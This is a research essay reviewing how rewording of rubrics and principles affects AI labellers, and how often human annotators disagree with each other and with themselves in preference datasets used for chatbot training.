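The most damaging edits probably don't count as rewording. Ding and colleagues describe their edits as preserving the criterion, but one edited helpfulness rubric favours shorter answers, and one edited harmlessness rubric treats not engaging as the safest choice. The cautious heartburn response should win under the second rubric, because the criterion has changed. Human and AI evaluators who compared the rubrics without knowing which was which still tended to prefer the edited versions, so a change of content can look like better drafting.

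Accuracy also fell across several labellers, most likely because they were all following the same new instruction, which suggests that the change was in content rather than wording. The search used only one labeller, Qwen3-14B, but the same harmlessness rubric lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B from 82.2% to 60.5% and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 73.1% to 54.3%. A majority vote of three labellers recovered at most 3.7 points on any dataset. In the study by Weng and colleagues, by contrast, different labellers mostly changed their labels on different records.

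Ding and colleagues then trained chatbots on the labels and had a third model compare them. On the second dataset, the chatbot trained on labels from the edited rubric beat the one trained on labels from the original rubric only about 40% of the time. It also lost more often than it won on the first dataset, where the labeller's measured accuracy had hardly changed. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports the same effect, with the same maximum of 27.9 points, and seems to be a shorter account of this work, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

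Validation can also fail because the labeller doesn't penalise bad answers enough. *RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, kept the rubrics fixed and altered the answers in HealthBench and WildBench, two benchmarks that use AI labellers. Negating sentences lowered scores sharply, but irrelevant additions often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. A labeller that barely penalises padding might also look very stable when principles are reworded. This result is a reason to test whether labels change when they should, but it is not evidence about the wording of principles.

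### Does the scoring method create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research came from how researchers scored the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. One conventional method scores a model by the probability it assigns to each answer option. With that method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model compared Gemma 2's answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

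The objection is sound for the studies it addresses. If a scoring program marks a correct answer wrong because of its unexpected format, the error is in the scoring. On MATH, where conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

Average accuracy can stay stable while results on individual questions change. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result (correct or incorrect) under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 52%. These figures count any change across the 12 templates, so results would differ less often between two templates. Changes on individual items matter for preference data because training uses each label separately, even if average accuracy is stable.

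Bellibatlu and colleagues correctly reply that Hua and colleagues compare ways of scoring a model, whereas *JudgeSense* tests the AI labeller that does the scoring. If AI labellers make benchmark results less sensitive to wording, it becomes more important to know how sensitive the labellers themselves are. Hua and colleagues varied the questions put to the models under test but kept the labeller's instructions essentially fixed. Their labeller also had an easier task, deciding only whether an answer matched a known correct one.

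A second part of the reply is weaker. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their strict reading of answers rules out inflation from lenient scoring, but Hua and colleagues worry about scoring that is too strict. *JudgeSense* counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so this objection could apply to it. The data are a better reply. Magistral Small gave no unreadable answers on the preference task and still had an excess flip rate of 11.2%. Llama 3.1 8B gave none on coherence and had an excess of 33.2%. The objection is stronger for relevance, where 9.2% of Gemma 4 31B's answers were unreadable.

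### The missing test of principles

A direct test would reword a written principle without changing its meaning and have a labeller choose between the same two responses under each version. It would then compare how often the choice changes between versions with how often it changes when the same version is rerun. None of the experiments above does all of this.

| Study | What changes | What the labeller returns | Why it isn't a direct test |
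|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues (preference task) | The question asking which response is better | A choice between two responses | There is no written principle beyond "better" |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | The whole labelling prompt | A choice or a tie | The criteria and the reasoning change too |
| Ding and colleagues | The rubric | A choice between two responses | The edits can change what the rubric rewards |
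| Weng and colleagues | The safety policy | Safe or unsafe | The labeller judges one record at a time |
| *Framing Matters* | The case to be decided | A decision | The rule for deciding stays the same |
| Sharma and colleagues | The answers under assessment | A score | The rubric stays the same |
| Hua and colleagues | The questions put to other models | Whether an answer is correct | The labeller's instructions stay essentially the same |

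Only Ding and colleagues reword a written standard for pairwise preferences, and they don't establish that the rewording preserves its meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues study pairwise choices with a suitable baseline, while Weng and colleagues reword written standards and include human checks on the meaning. Their results can't simply be combined, because comparing two responses may be easier than deciding whether a single record meets a threshold, particularly when one response is much better.

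Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared positively and negatively framed constitutional principles in *C3AI*. They had Llama-3-8B choose between responses under 185 principles in 1,800 conversations. Positively framed principles, such as one asking for the most reliable response, had 27% higher odds of matching the human choice than negatively framed ones. At the average match rate of 57.8%, that is a difference of about six percentage points. However, the two groups contain different principles, so the difference may partly reflect content. For example, a principle against giving financial advice is negative in form and also asks for something that a principle about caring for people does not. Kyrychenko and colleagues illustrated the contrast with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but they didn't measure the effect of rewriting one as the other.

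Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the text of each principle fixed and changed the labeller. When two models both thought that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement about what a principle implies therefore exists before anyone rewords it. A model's inconsistency with itself would also make the effect of rewording harder to measure in a paraphrase test. If a labeller disagrees with itself on 19% of pairs because of errors spread evenly across them, the measured excess flip rate will be about 40% too small.

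Another gap is how people themselves react to reworded principles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes asking people whether they endorse logically equivalent principles equally, and gives "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as an example. The heartburn pair suggests these two principles may not be equivalent. Neither response deceives the user, so a rule against deception gives no reason to choose between them, but a rule in favour of honesty arguably favours the frank response because it tells the user the probable cause.

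## How often do people disagree in preference datasets?

When two people choose between the same two chatbot responses, they disagree on roughly 23% to 38% of pairs, with most estimates near 30%. Published figures vary far more, with raw agreement from about 60% to over 90% and kappa from 0.08 to 0.89. Most of this variation comes from how researchers treat ties and disputed pairs, who labels the pairs, and how similar the two responses are.

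### The early datasets

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired freelancers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The freelancers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, where random choices would have given 50%. Careless labelling can't be the main explanation for the disagreement, because OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

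Two years later, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's rankings of four to nine responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the people who ranked the responses agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, almost the same rate as for the summaries.

Anthropic found less agreement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its crowdworkers and researchers picked the same response only about 63% of the time, even though the dataset left out every comparison where the crowdworker had chosen the weakest available preference. This may be partly because the crowdworkers had written the conversations themselves and knew what they wanted from the chatbot, while the researchers had to guess. Anthropic also let the crowdworkers decide for themselves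 what "helpful" and "harmful" mean.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports much lower agreement between the researchers and their labellers, at 44% on one task and 38% on another. These figures aren't comparable with the newer ones because the labellers picked the best of several texts, so chance agreement was well below 50%.

### Ties

Counting ties can change an agreement rate by almost 20 percentage points. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part, two people agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner. Agreement fell to 63% when ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the responses were counted as a third possible answer. Chance agreement also fell, from 50% to 33%.

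Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared trained in-house annotators with people hired from the general public. Both groups marked the first response as better, the same or worse on 209 pairs. Their verdicts matched on 70% of the pairs and were opposite on 4.5%. On "better" and "worse" items alone, they matched on 77% and were opposite on 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs that one of the groups called a tie. If those are dropped too, as in the 81% figure from MT-Bench, the two groups agree about 92% of the time.

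The published rates and counts are enough to work out approximately how the verdicts compared:

| | MT-Bench, first part | MT-Bench, second part | In-house and public annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Opposite winners | 13% | 12% | 4.5% |
| One side calls a tie | 24% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Both call a tie | 9% | 12% | 17% |
| **Agreement with ties as a third answer** | 63% | 67% | 70% |
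| **Agreement with ties dropped** | 81% | 82% | 92% |
| **Agreement with each tie replaced by a coin flip** | 71% | 71% | 74% |

In most disagreements, one person calls a tie and another picks a winner. An AI labeller that has to choose A or B must pick a winner even for pairs that people would call a tie. The 81% and 92% figures leave out between a third and two fifths of the pairs, so they make people look more consistent than they would be if they had to choose A or B for every pair.

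The last row is a better guide. It estimates how often people would agree if they had to choose and picked at random whenever they saw no difference. True agreement would be higher if people lean slightly the same way on those pairs. Still, when ties are treated the same way, headline figures as different as 63%, 81% and 92% become 71% to 74%.

How often people call ties also depends on personal habit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, one annotator never called a tie and another did so on 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators who called more ties tended to agree less with the group's overall ranking. A disagreement rate that counts ties as a third answer therefore partly measures how willing people are to pick one option over the other.

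### Removing disagreement before measuring it

Reported agreement is very high for some datasets because their makers first removed much of the disagreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers then kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. They also removed any pair for which someone had said that neither response was valid. Agreement on the remaining 40,476 pairs, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.890.

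Random labels would produce nearly the same result. If five people ignored the responses and each picked one of the six steps at random, at least three would always favour the same response. Their ratings would then be within two points of each other, so the procedure would keep every pair. Weighted kappa among the three closest ratings would be about 0.88. With three people, the procedure would discard 72% of the pairs, and kappa on the rest would be 0.83.

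The real labels are clearly not random. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the previous best. RM-Bench tests whether such models rate the better response higher. But we can learn almost nothing about how often people disagree from a kappa of 0.89 after this kind of filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the high figure partly to the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

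The public version of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, has about 10,000 pairs and leaves out those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues restored them, bringing the total to about 12,000, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. HelpSteer2-Preference, a filtered set from the same series, has a kappa of 0.878. Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 0.389 is based on differences between separate ratings of the two responses, while the 0.878 is based on direct comparisons.

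Zhang and colleagues got an even lower kappa, 0.268, for MultiPref, in which four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie. On 39% of the pairs, at least one person preferred each response. That figure excludes pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or a tie. Two randomly chosen people would disagree less often, because one dissenter out of four is enough for a pair to count. Even if every pair in the 39% had split two against two, two randomly chosen people would have picked opposite responses on only 26% of the full set.

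Converting these kappas into raw agreement requires knowing how often people used each answer. A rough conversion is possible for *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), where people chose between two descriptions of a sound and Fleiss' kappa was between 0.41 and 0.45. If both options were chosen equally often and ties were rare, raw agreement would be 70% to 72%, close to the figures for text.

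Researchers can also filter when they choose the pairs. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had two people rate each response from 1 to 5 and excluded responses whose ratings differed by more than a point. They then paired responses that scored above 3 with responses that scored 2 or less. People would rarely disagree about such pairs, and would also disagree less than usual about the preference items in *JudgeSense*, which all had a clear human majority.

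### Who labels, and what they have to decide

Screening labellers doesn't reliably make them agree more. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had screened for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful responses, which don't necessarily make people agree about which response is better.

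*AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 questions and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time. Even so, a worker from this group matched the majority of three others on only 66% of pairs. Selecting workers this way may make human disagreement look smaller than it is, because it favours people who already think like the researchers.

Agreement can be very low between different kinds of labellers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write short and long answers, most of them with deliberate flaws such as factual errors or bad grammar. Crowdworkers and experts judged 200 of the same comparisons, with a tie option, and kappa between the two groups was only 0.08. Crowdworkers ranked longer answers with several major factual errors above short, correct ones, while experts did the reverse. The result shows the risk of using labellers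 who don't check facts, but it is little guide to agreement on ordinary pairs, because the answers were designed to set one flaw against another.

People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed on 61.7% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged the two separately. People who judge one criterion at a time don't have to decide how much safety matters compared with helpfulness. The heartburn principle would probably work more like an overall preference, since labellers have to weigh honesty against risk to apply it.

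Guidance can raise agreement further. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators received a list of key features for each prompt, some written by an AI model. They chose the five they thought most important before deciding. They agreed on 70% of helpfulness pairs and 86% of harmlessness pairs. The harmlessness figure is almost 20 points above the safety figure from *Safe RLHF*. The lists may have steered people towards the same answer, though the harmlessness pairs may also have been easier. Discussion has an even stronger effect. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked through.

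### How close the two responses are

The same OpenAI researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which set a model's summary against one written by a person. They agreed on only about 65% of the hardest, which compared two summaries sampled from a single model. Since the people and the task were the same, the 15-point gap mostly reflects the difficulty of the pairs.

The hard end of that range is more relevant to AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, as in much preference training, both responses come from the same model, so they are often of similar quality. People will agree more on a benchmark that compares strong chatbots with weak ones than on this kind of training data.

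In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students labelled 300 pairs of Chinese responses and agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of them, even though they could call a tie. Agreement may have been this high because the responses were varied. They came from 65 models with between 0.5 billion and 236 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues sorted the responses to each prompt into five groups and took one from each, which makes near-identical pairs less likely.

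### Agreement with a majority

A person agrees more often with a majority of other people than with any one of them, because a majority vote cancels out some individual choices. If a share p of people prefer the first response, two random people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A majority of three prefers the first response with probability m = p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so another person agrees with that majority with probability

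p·m + (1 − p)(1 − m)

With p = 0.8, a person agrees with another person 68% of the time and with a majority of three people 74% of the time. In OpenAI's summarisation data, agreement with the researchers rose similarly, from 72% to 77%, when OpenAI used the most common label from three labellers instead of one person's label.

The 66% from *AlpacaFarm* therefore has to be lowered before it can be compared with agreement between two people. If opinion is split in the same proportion on every pair, the formulas give 62% for two people. If everyone agrees on some pairs and opinion is split 50/50 on the rest, the figure stays at 66%. The true rate should lie between 62% and 66% if the labellers are interchangeable and work independently.

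People match the majority more often than they match each other, and the gap is much larger if their own votes count toward that majority. Three people who agree with each other 66% of the time will match their own majority 83% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* avoided this by leaving the vote of the person being compared out of the majority.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that individual AI models, too, generally agree more with the majority of three human coders than with single coders. A model's agreement with a majority should therefore never be compared with two people's agreement with each other. The paper also warns that the majority isn't necessarily more accurate, since voting can override a defensible minority reading.

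### Which figures can serve as a yardstick?

An AI labeller's flip rate comes from comparing two individual labels on a two-way choice. A fair human baseline should therefore compare one person with another, allow no ties, and keep the disputed pairs. The last column of the table shows how often two people would disagree on such a choice, based on the conversions above for ties and majorities. It is blank where a dataset's published figures don't allow a sound estimate.

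| Data | Who labelled | Labels per pair | Answer options and ties | Raw agreement | Kappa | Two-way disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Trained freelancers | Usually 1, more on shared pairs | 9-point scale, indifference left out | 72% | | 28% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened contractors | 2 or more on shared pairs | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 72.6% | | 27% |
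| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened contractors | 2 or more on shared pairs | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 77.3% | | 23% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | Crowdworkers against researchers | 1, plus researchers' labels on a sample | Two-way choice, weakest preferences left out | 63% | | 37% |
| *AlpacaFarm*, 2023 | 16 selected crowdworkers | 3, plus 1 held out | Two-way choice, no ties | 66% with a majority | | 34–38% |
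| MT-Bench, 2023 | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Varies | A, B or tie | 63–67% with ties, 81–82% without | | 29% |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowdworkers | 2 or more | Helpfulness, safety or overall preference | 69.0%, 66.5%, 61.7% | | 31%, 33%, 38% |
| Wu and Aji, 2023 | Crowdworkers against experts | 1 from each group | A, B or tie | | 0.08 | |
| *RMB*, 2024 | Students with lists of key features | 3 | Helpfulness or harmlessness | 70%, 86% | | 30%, 14% |
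| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Trained annotators against the public | 1 verdict from each group | Better, same or worse | 70% with ties, about 92% without | | 26% |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Four annotators per pair | 4 | A or B, slightly or significantly better, or tie | | 0.268, weighted | |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Three to five annotators per pair | 3 to 5 | Difference between two ratings from 1 to 5 | | 0.389, weighted | |
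| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Over 6,400 annotators, including specialists | 3 to 5, closest 3 kept | Six-step scale, no ties | | 0.890, weighted, after filtering | |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Three PhD students | 3 | A, B or tie | 77–80% with ties | | |
| Audio captions, 2025 | Four annotators | 4 | Choice between captions, with ties | | 0.41–0.45 | |

The most direct measures come from the OpenAI summaries, InstructGPT and the separate questions in *Safe RLHF*, which show disagreement rates of 23% to 33%. The converted figures from *AlpacaFarm*, MT-Bench and Yan and colleagues range from 26% to 38%. Anthropic's 37% is useful for estimating how often a developer's staff would overrule the labellers, which is a slightly different question.

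The 14% for harmlessness in *RMB* is well below this range. The lists of key features make it a doubtful baseline, but it shows that 30% is too high for some tasks. A developer whose pairs usually include one plainly harmful response should expect much less disagreement, and should measure the human baseline on those pairs instead of using one from this table.

Some of the 30% comes from people being inconsistent with themselves rather than disagreeing with each other about which response is better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

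## How much of human disagreement is about content?

No one has measured how much of the roughly 30% disagreement between people is about content. Much of it could come from people who would answer differently on another day. When ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, they preferred the same response both times in only 68% of cases. But there is also good evidence that people differ in lasting ways, for example over length, format and acceptable risk.

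### Asking the same person twice

The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both, one with access to the participant's personal details and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices.

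| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One response much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| One response slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

It makes sense that strong preferences last better than slight ones, but with so few comparisons the 15-point gap could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the overall rate is 57% to 77%, which is too narrow because the calculation doesn't account for the answers coming from only ten people.

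Some of the other 32% may not be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". If all 24 of these changes went from a preference to a tie, and people who have to choose between equals pick at random, only 16% would have switched sides. The 75 comparisons leave out any that participants first called a tie, although ties made up 18% of the study's judgments. If ties are added in that proportion, again with random picks, people would disagree with themselves on 22% to 35% of two-way choices. Two different people disagree at about the same rate in the datasets of the previous section.

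People seem to be more consistent on some other tasks. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators gave subjective labels to examples of overused antithesis in research papers. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator kept the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again much later, with the responses in the opposite order, their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points. Two annotators rating the same pair differed by at least two points in 16% to 22% of comparisons. Those cases alone make the average gap between annotators at least 0.32 to 0.44 points, so they probably disagreed with each other more than with their own earlier ratings.

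Expertise doesn't guarantee stable labels. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, three times over several months. The expert had designed the labels, yet kappa between rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29. Many changes followed a pattern, with the same function starting one step earlier or later in the text, so unstable labels can still contain information about how someone reads.

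### Scores on similar prompts

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the answers in preference datasets aren't preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

- Non-attitude: the person has no opinion but answers anyway.
- Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out, and something else may stand out next time.
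- Measurement artifact: the answer reflects a problem with the task, such as a misread response.
- Genuine preference: the answer reflects the person's values or tastes, and tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

The distinction is useful, but the data show less about how common each type is than the paper suggests. Its main measure counts cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart, out of 100, on similar prompts. By this measure, the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of the pairs.

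That figure overstates inconsistency, because people in PRISM scored responses, and similar prompts can have very different responses. Of the 136 PRISM pairs that the team filtered for closer study, only 65 had identical responses. The measured inconsistency rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If people were reacting inconsistently to the prompts, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. This suggests that differences between the responses explain many of the gaps.

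The strongest cases are 44 exact repeats, with the same prompt, response and model. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the 44 as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. They included only repeats with scores at least 15 points apart, so these cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. Eighteen were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, which matter little in preference training. A changed score also doesn't necessarily mean a changed preference, since a person who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks the responses the same way.

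The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases. But a language model had written these prompts as variants meant to differ in harmfulness, so people had good reason to score some of them differently.

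In Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis, one of the researchers judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. People scored that prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, so in over 40% of these cases people were making the distinction the researchers expected.

The three pairs the researcher judged equivalent are a better test. About 29% of the scores on these pairs differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

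| Prompts judged equivalent | Average harm scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Random slips should mostly cancel out over about 90 people, so they can't explain the 15-point gap on the reactor prompts. Either most people reacted to the wording the same way, or they saw a real difference, for instance because only one version mentions ignoring alarms. The app prompts are stronger evidence of instability, because the averages are almost the same while many individual scores are far apart. But one app prompt rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other is a request for detailed steps, so people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

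Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here they use another measure of consistency, which compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. By this measure, someone who scores every privacy prompt at 90 counts as more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild privacy risks from serious ones. This may be why "consistent" annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, though Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as unstable annotators being biased towards leniency.

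The 18.6% figure is doubtful. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the team used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when it used only the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, while 18.6% is close to the sum of the two counts (28 of 150, or 18.7%). PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts, so using a random half of the annotators would probably reverse some verdicts too, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

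### Changing the question put to people

People's labels also depend on how a task is set up. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. All the annotators read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, but the layouts differed in whether the questions about the two shared a screen and in which came first.

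Annotators found the least hate speech (26.8% of labels) and the least offensive language (51.6%) when both questions appeared on the same screen. The hate speech figure rose to 33.5% when annotators answered that question for all their tweets before starting the offensive language question. The offensive language figure rose to 59.0% when they completed the offensive language question first. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

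These shifts of about 7 percentage points are too large to ignore, but they don't necessarily create much disagreement. Under the formula for the excess flip rate, a shift of 7 points on every tweet adds about half a percentage point to the disagreement between people who saw different layouts. It adds more if the layout affects some tweets more than others. Majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately on hate speech, with alpha between 0.48 and 0.60. But each layout had its own annotators, and no second group repeated any layout, so the moderate agreement partly reflects ordinary differences between people.

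Within a preference dataset, all annotators usually see the same layout. If the layout shifts their choices in the same direction, it biases the labels without making annotators disagree more. It adds to the human baseline only if annotators react to it differently.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, varied the wording of the instructions they gave crowdworkers. Some versions asked for the words in a film review that "support" its sentiment, and others asked for the words that are "critical for predicting" it. Some versions also replaced "word" with "part". Three people labelled each text under each wording, so the researchers could compare agreement within a wording with agreement across wordings, much as one could with an AI labeller.

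Agreement was mostly poor both across wordings and within each of these vague wordings, so the rewording can't explain all of the disagreement. Changing "support" to "critical for predicting" reduced the share of words that people marked in film reviews from 36% to 29%, but increased it from 32% to 43% in a set of common-sense questions. The two phrases may differ in meaning, since a word can support a conclusion without being critical to it.

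Agreement on the film reviews was highest when Chiang and Lee gave people a more precise instruction, which was to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. Some disagreement under a vague principle may therefore come from different guesses about the task. A clearer principle could remove that disagreement, which is much easier to fix than a difference in values.

Carelessness is a separate problem. Chiang and Lee warned workers that they would reject any submission with no marked words. Even so, on common-sense questions, about 17% of submissions from workers with approval rates above 80% had no marked words, compared with about 1.7% from workers with rates above 95%.

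### Evidence of lasting differences

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories from 100 examples per dataset, and three of the researchers then labeled another 50 from each. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
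|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
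| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The catalogue makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. When one response is much longer than the other, a reader can always name length as a cause of the disagreement, even if an annotator clicked at random. Coding pairs on which everyone agreed would help, because if length differs just as often in those pairs, it explains little of the disagreement. The researchers' agreement with each other on the causes was moderate, with kappa just under 0.6.

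Disagreement is most likely to be about content when some annotators strongly prefer one response and others strongly prefer the other. This happened in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The three-day retest suggests that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones. If so, slips should explain fewer of these disagreements than of others.

Experts can disagree in ways that carelessness doesn't explain. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Reliability was poor on every factor, with intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One psychiatrist (A) scored higher than another (C) in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, a consistent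 lean that random slips wouldn't produce. The gap was widest on whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, where C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases that A gave a 4.

In interviews, psychiatrist A described putting safety first, C emphasised cultural context, and the third cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help. Jafari and colleagues argue that the ratings follow from these outlooks. Part of their argument is that C found the responses less helpful and more harmful than the others did. That requires a 5 on the harm factors to mean severe harm, but they describe 5 as the best score on every factor. If 5 is the best score, C saw the least harm, and C's outlook seems less coherent.

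The ratings also don't show how often these psychiatrists would disagree about a preference label, because a strict rater and a lenient one can rank two responses identically. Rater C gave 92% of the responses a 2 for clarity about limits, so C would rarely favour one response over another on that factor.

Personal background explains a little of the disagreement about harm. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated people rated them as less harmful. Traits like these accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between them. These figures understate lasting differences between people, because two people with the same education and politics can still have different values.

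Some researchers argue that datasets should preserve such differences instead of merging them into one label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can be right. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and treat this variation as valuable in itself, since it reflects the diversity of human values. They ask developers to publish each annotator's labels. This seems sensible even for a developer who needs a single label, because nobody can study the disagreement after the labels are merged.

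Xu and colleagues exclude errors from the variation they want to keep, but acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tried to separate them in *VariErr NLI* with two rounds of annotation. People first explained their labels, then judged whether each label and its explanation made sense. This can expose a misreading, but someone who explains a label well might still choose a different one next week.

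### Estimating the stable part

The calculation that separates wording effects from noise also works for two people, if p and q are the probabilities that each of them picks the frank heartburn response on a given day:

disagreement between them − average self-disagreement = (p − q)²

For example, suppose two people have opposite settled preferences on 20% of pairs and the same preference on the rest, and each slips on one answer in ten. They disagree with each other on 30.8% of pairs, close to the typical human baseline, and with themselves on 18% when asked twice. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives an estimate of 12.8%, which is below the true 20% because slips shrink the estimate, as they do with a noisy AI labeller. Slips also produce much of the visible disagreement in this example.

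*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports self-disagreement of 22% to 35%. Subtracting that from a human baseline of 30%, the formula gives between −5 and 8 percentage points. This isn't a valid estimate, because the two rates come from different people judging different kinds of pairs, but it does show that we can't assume the whole 30% is about content.

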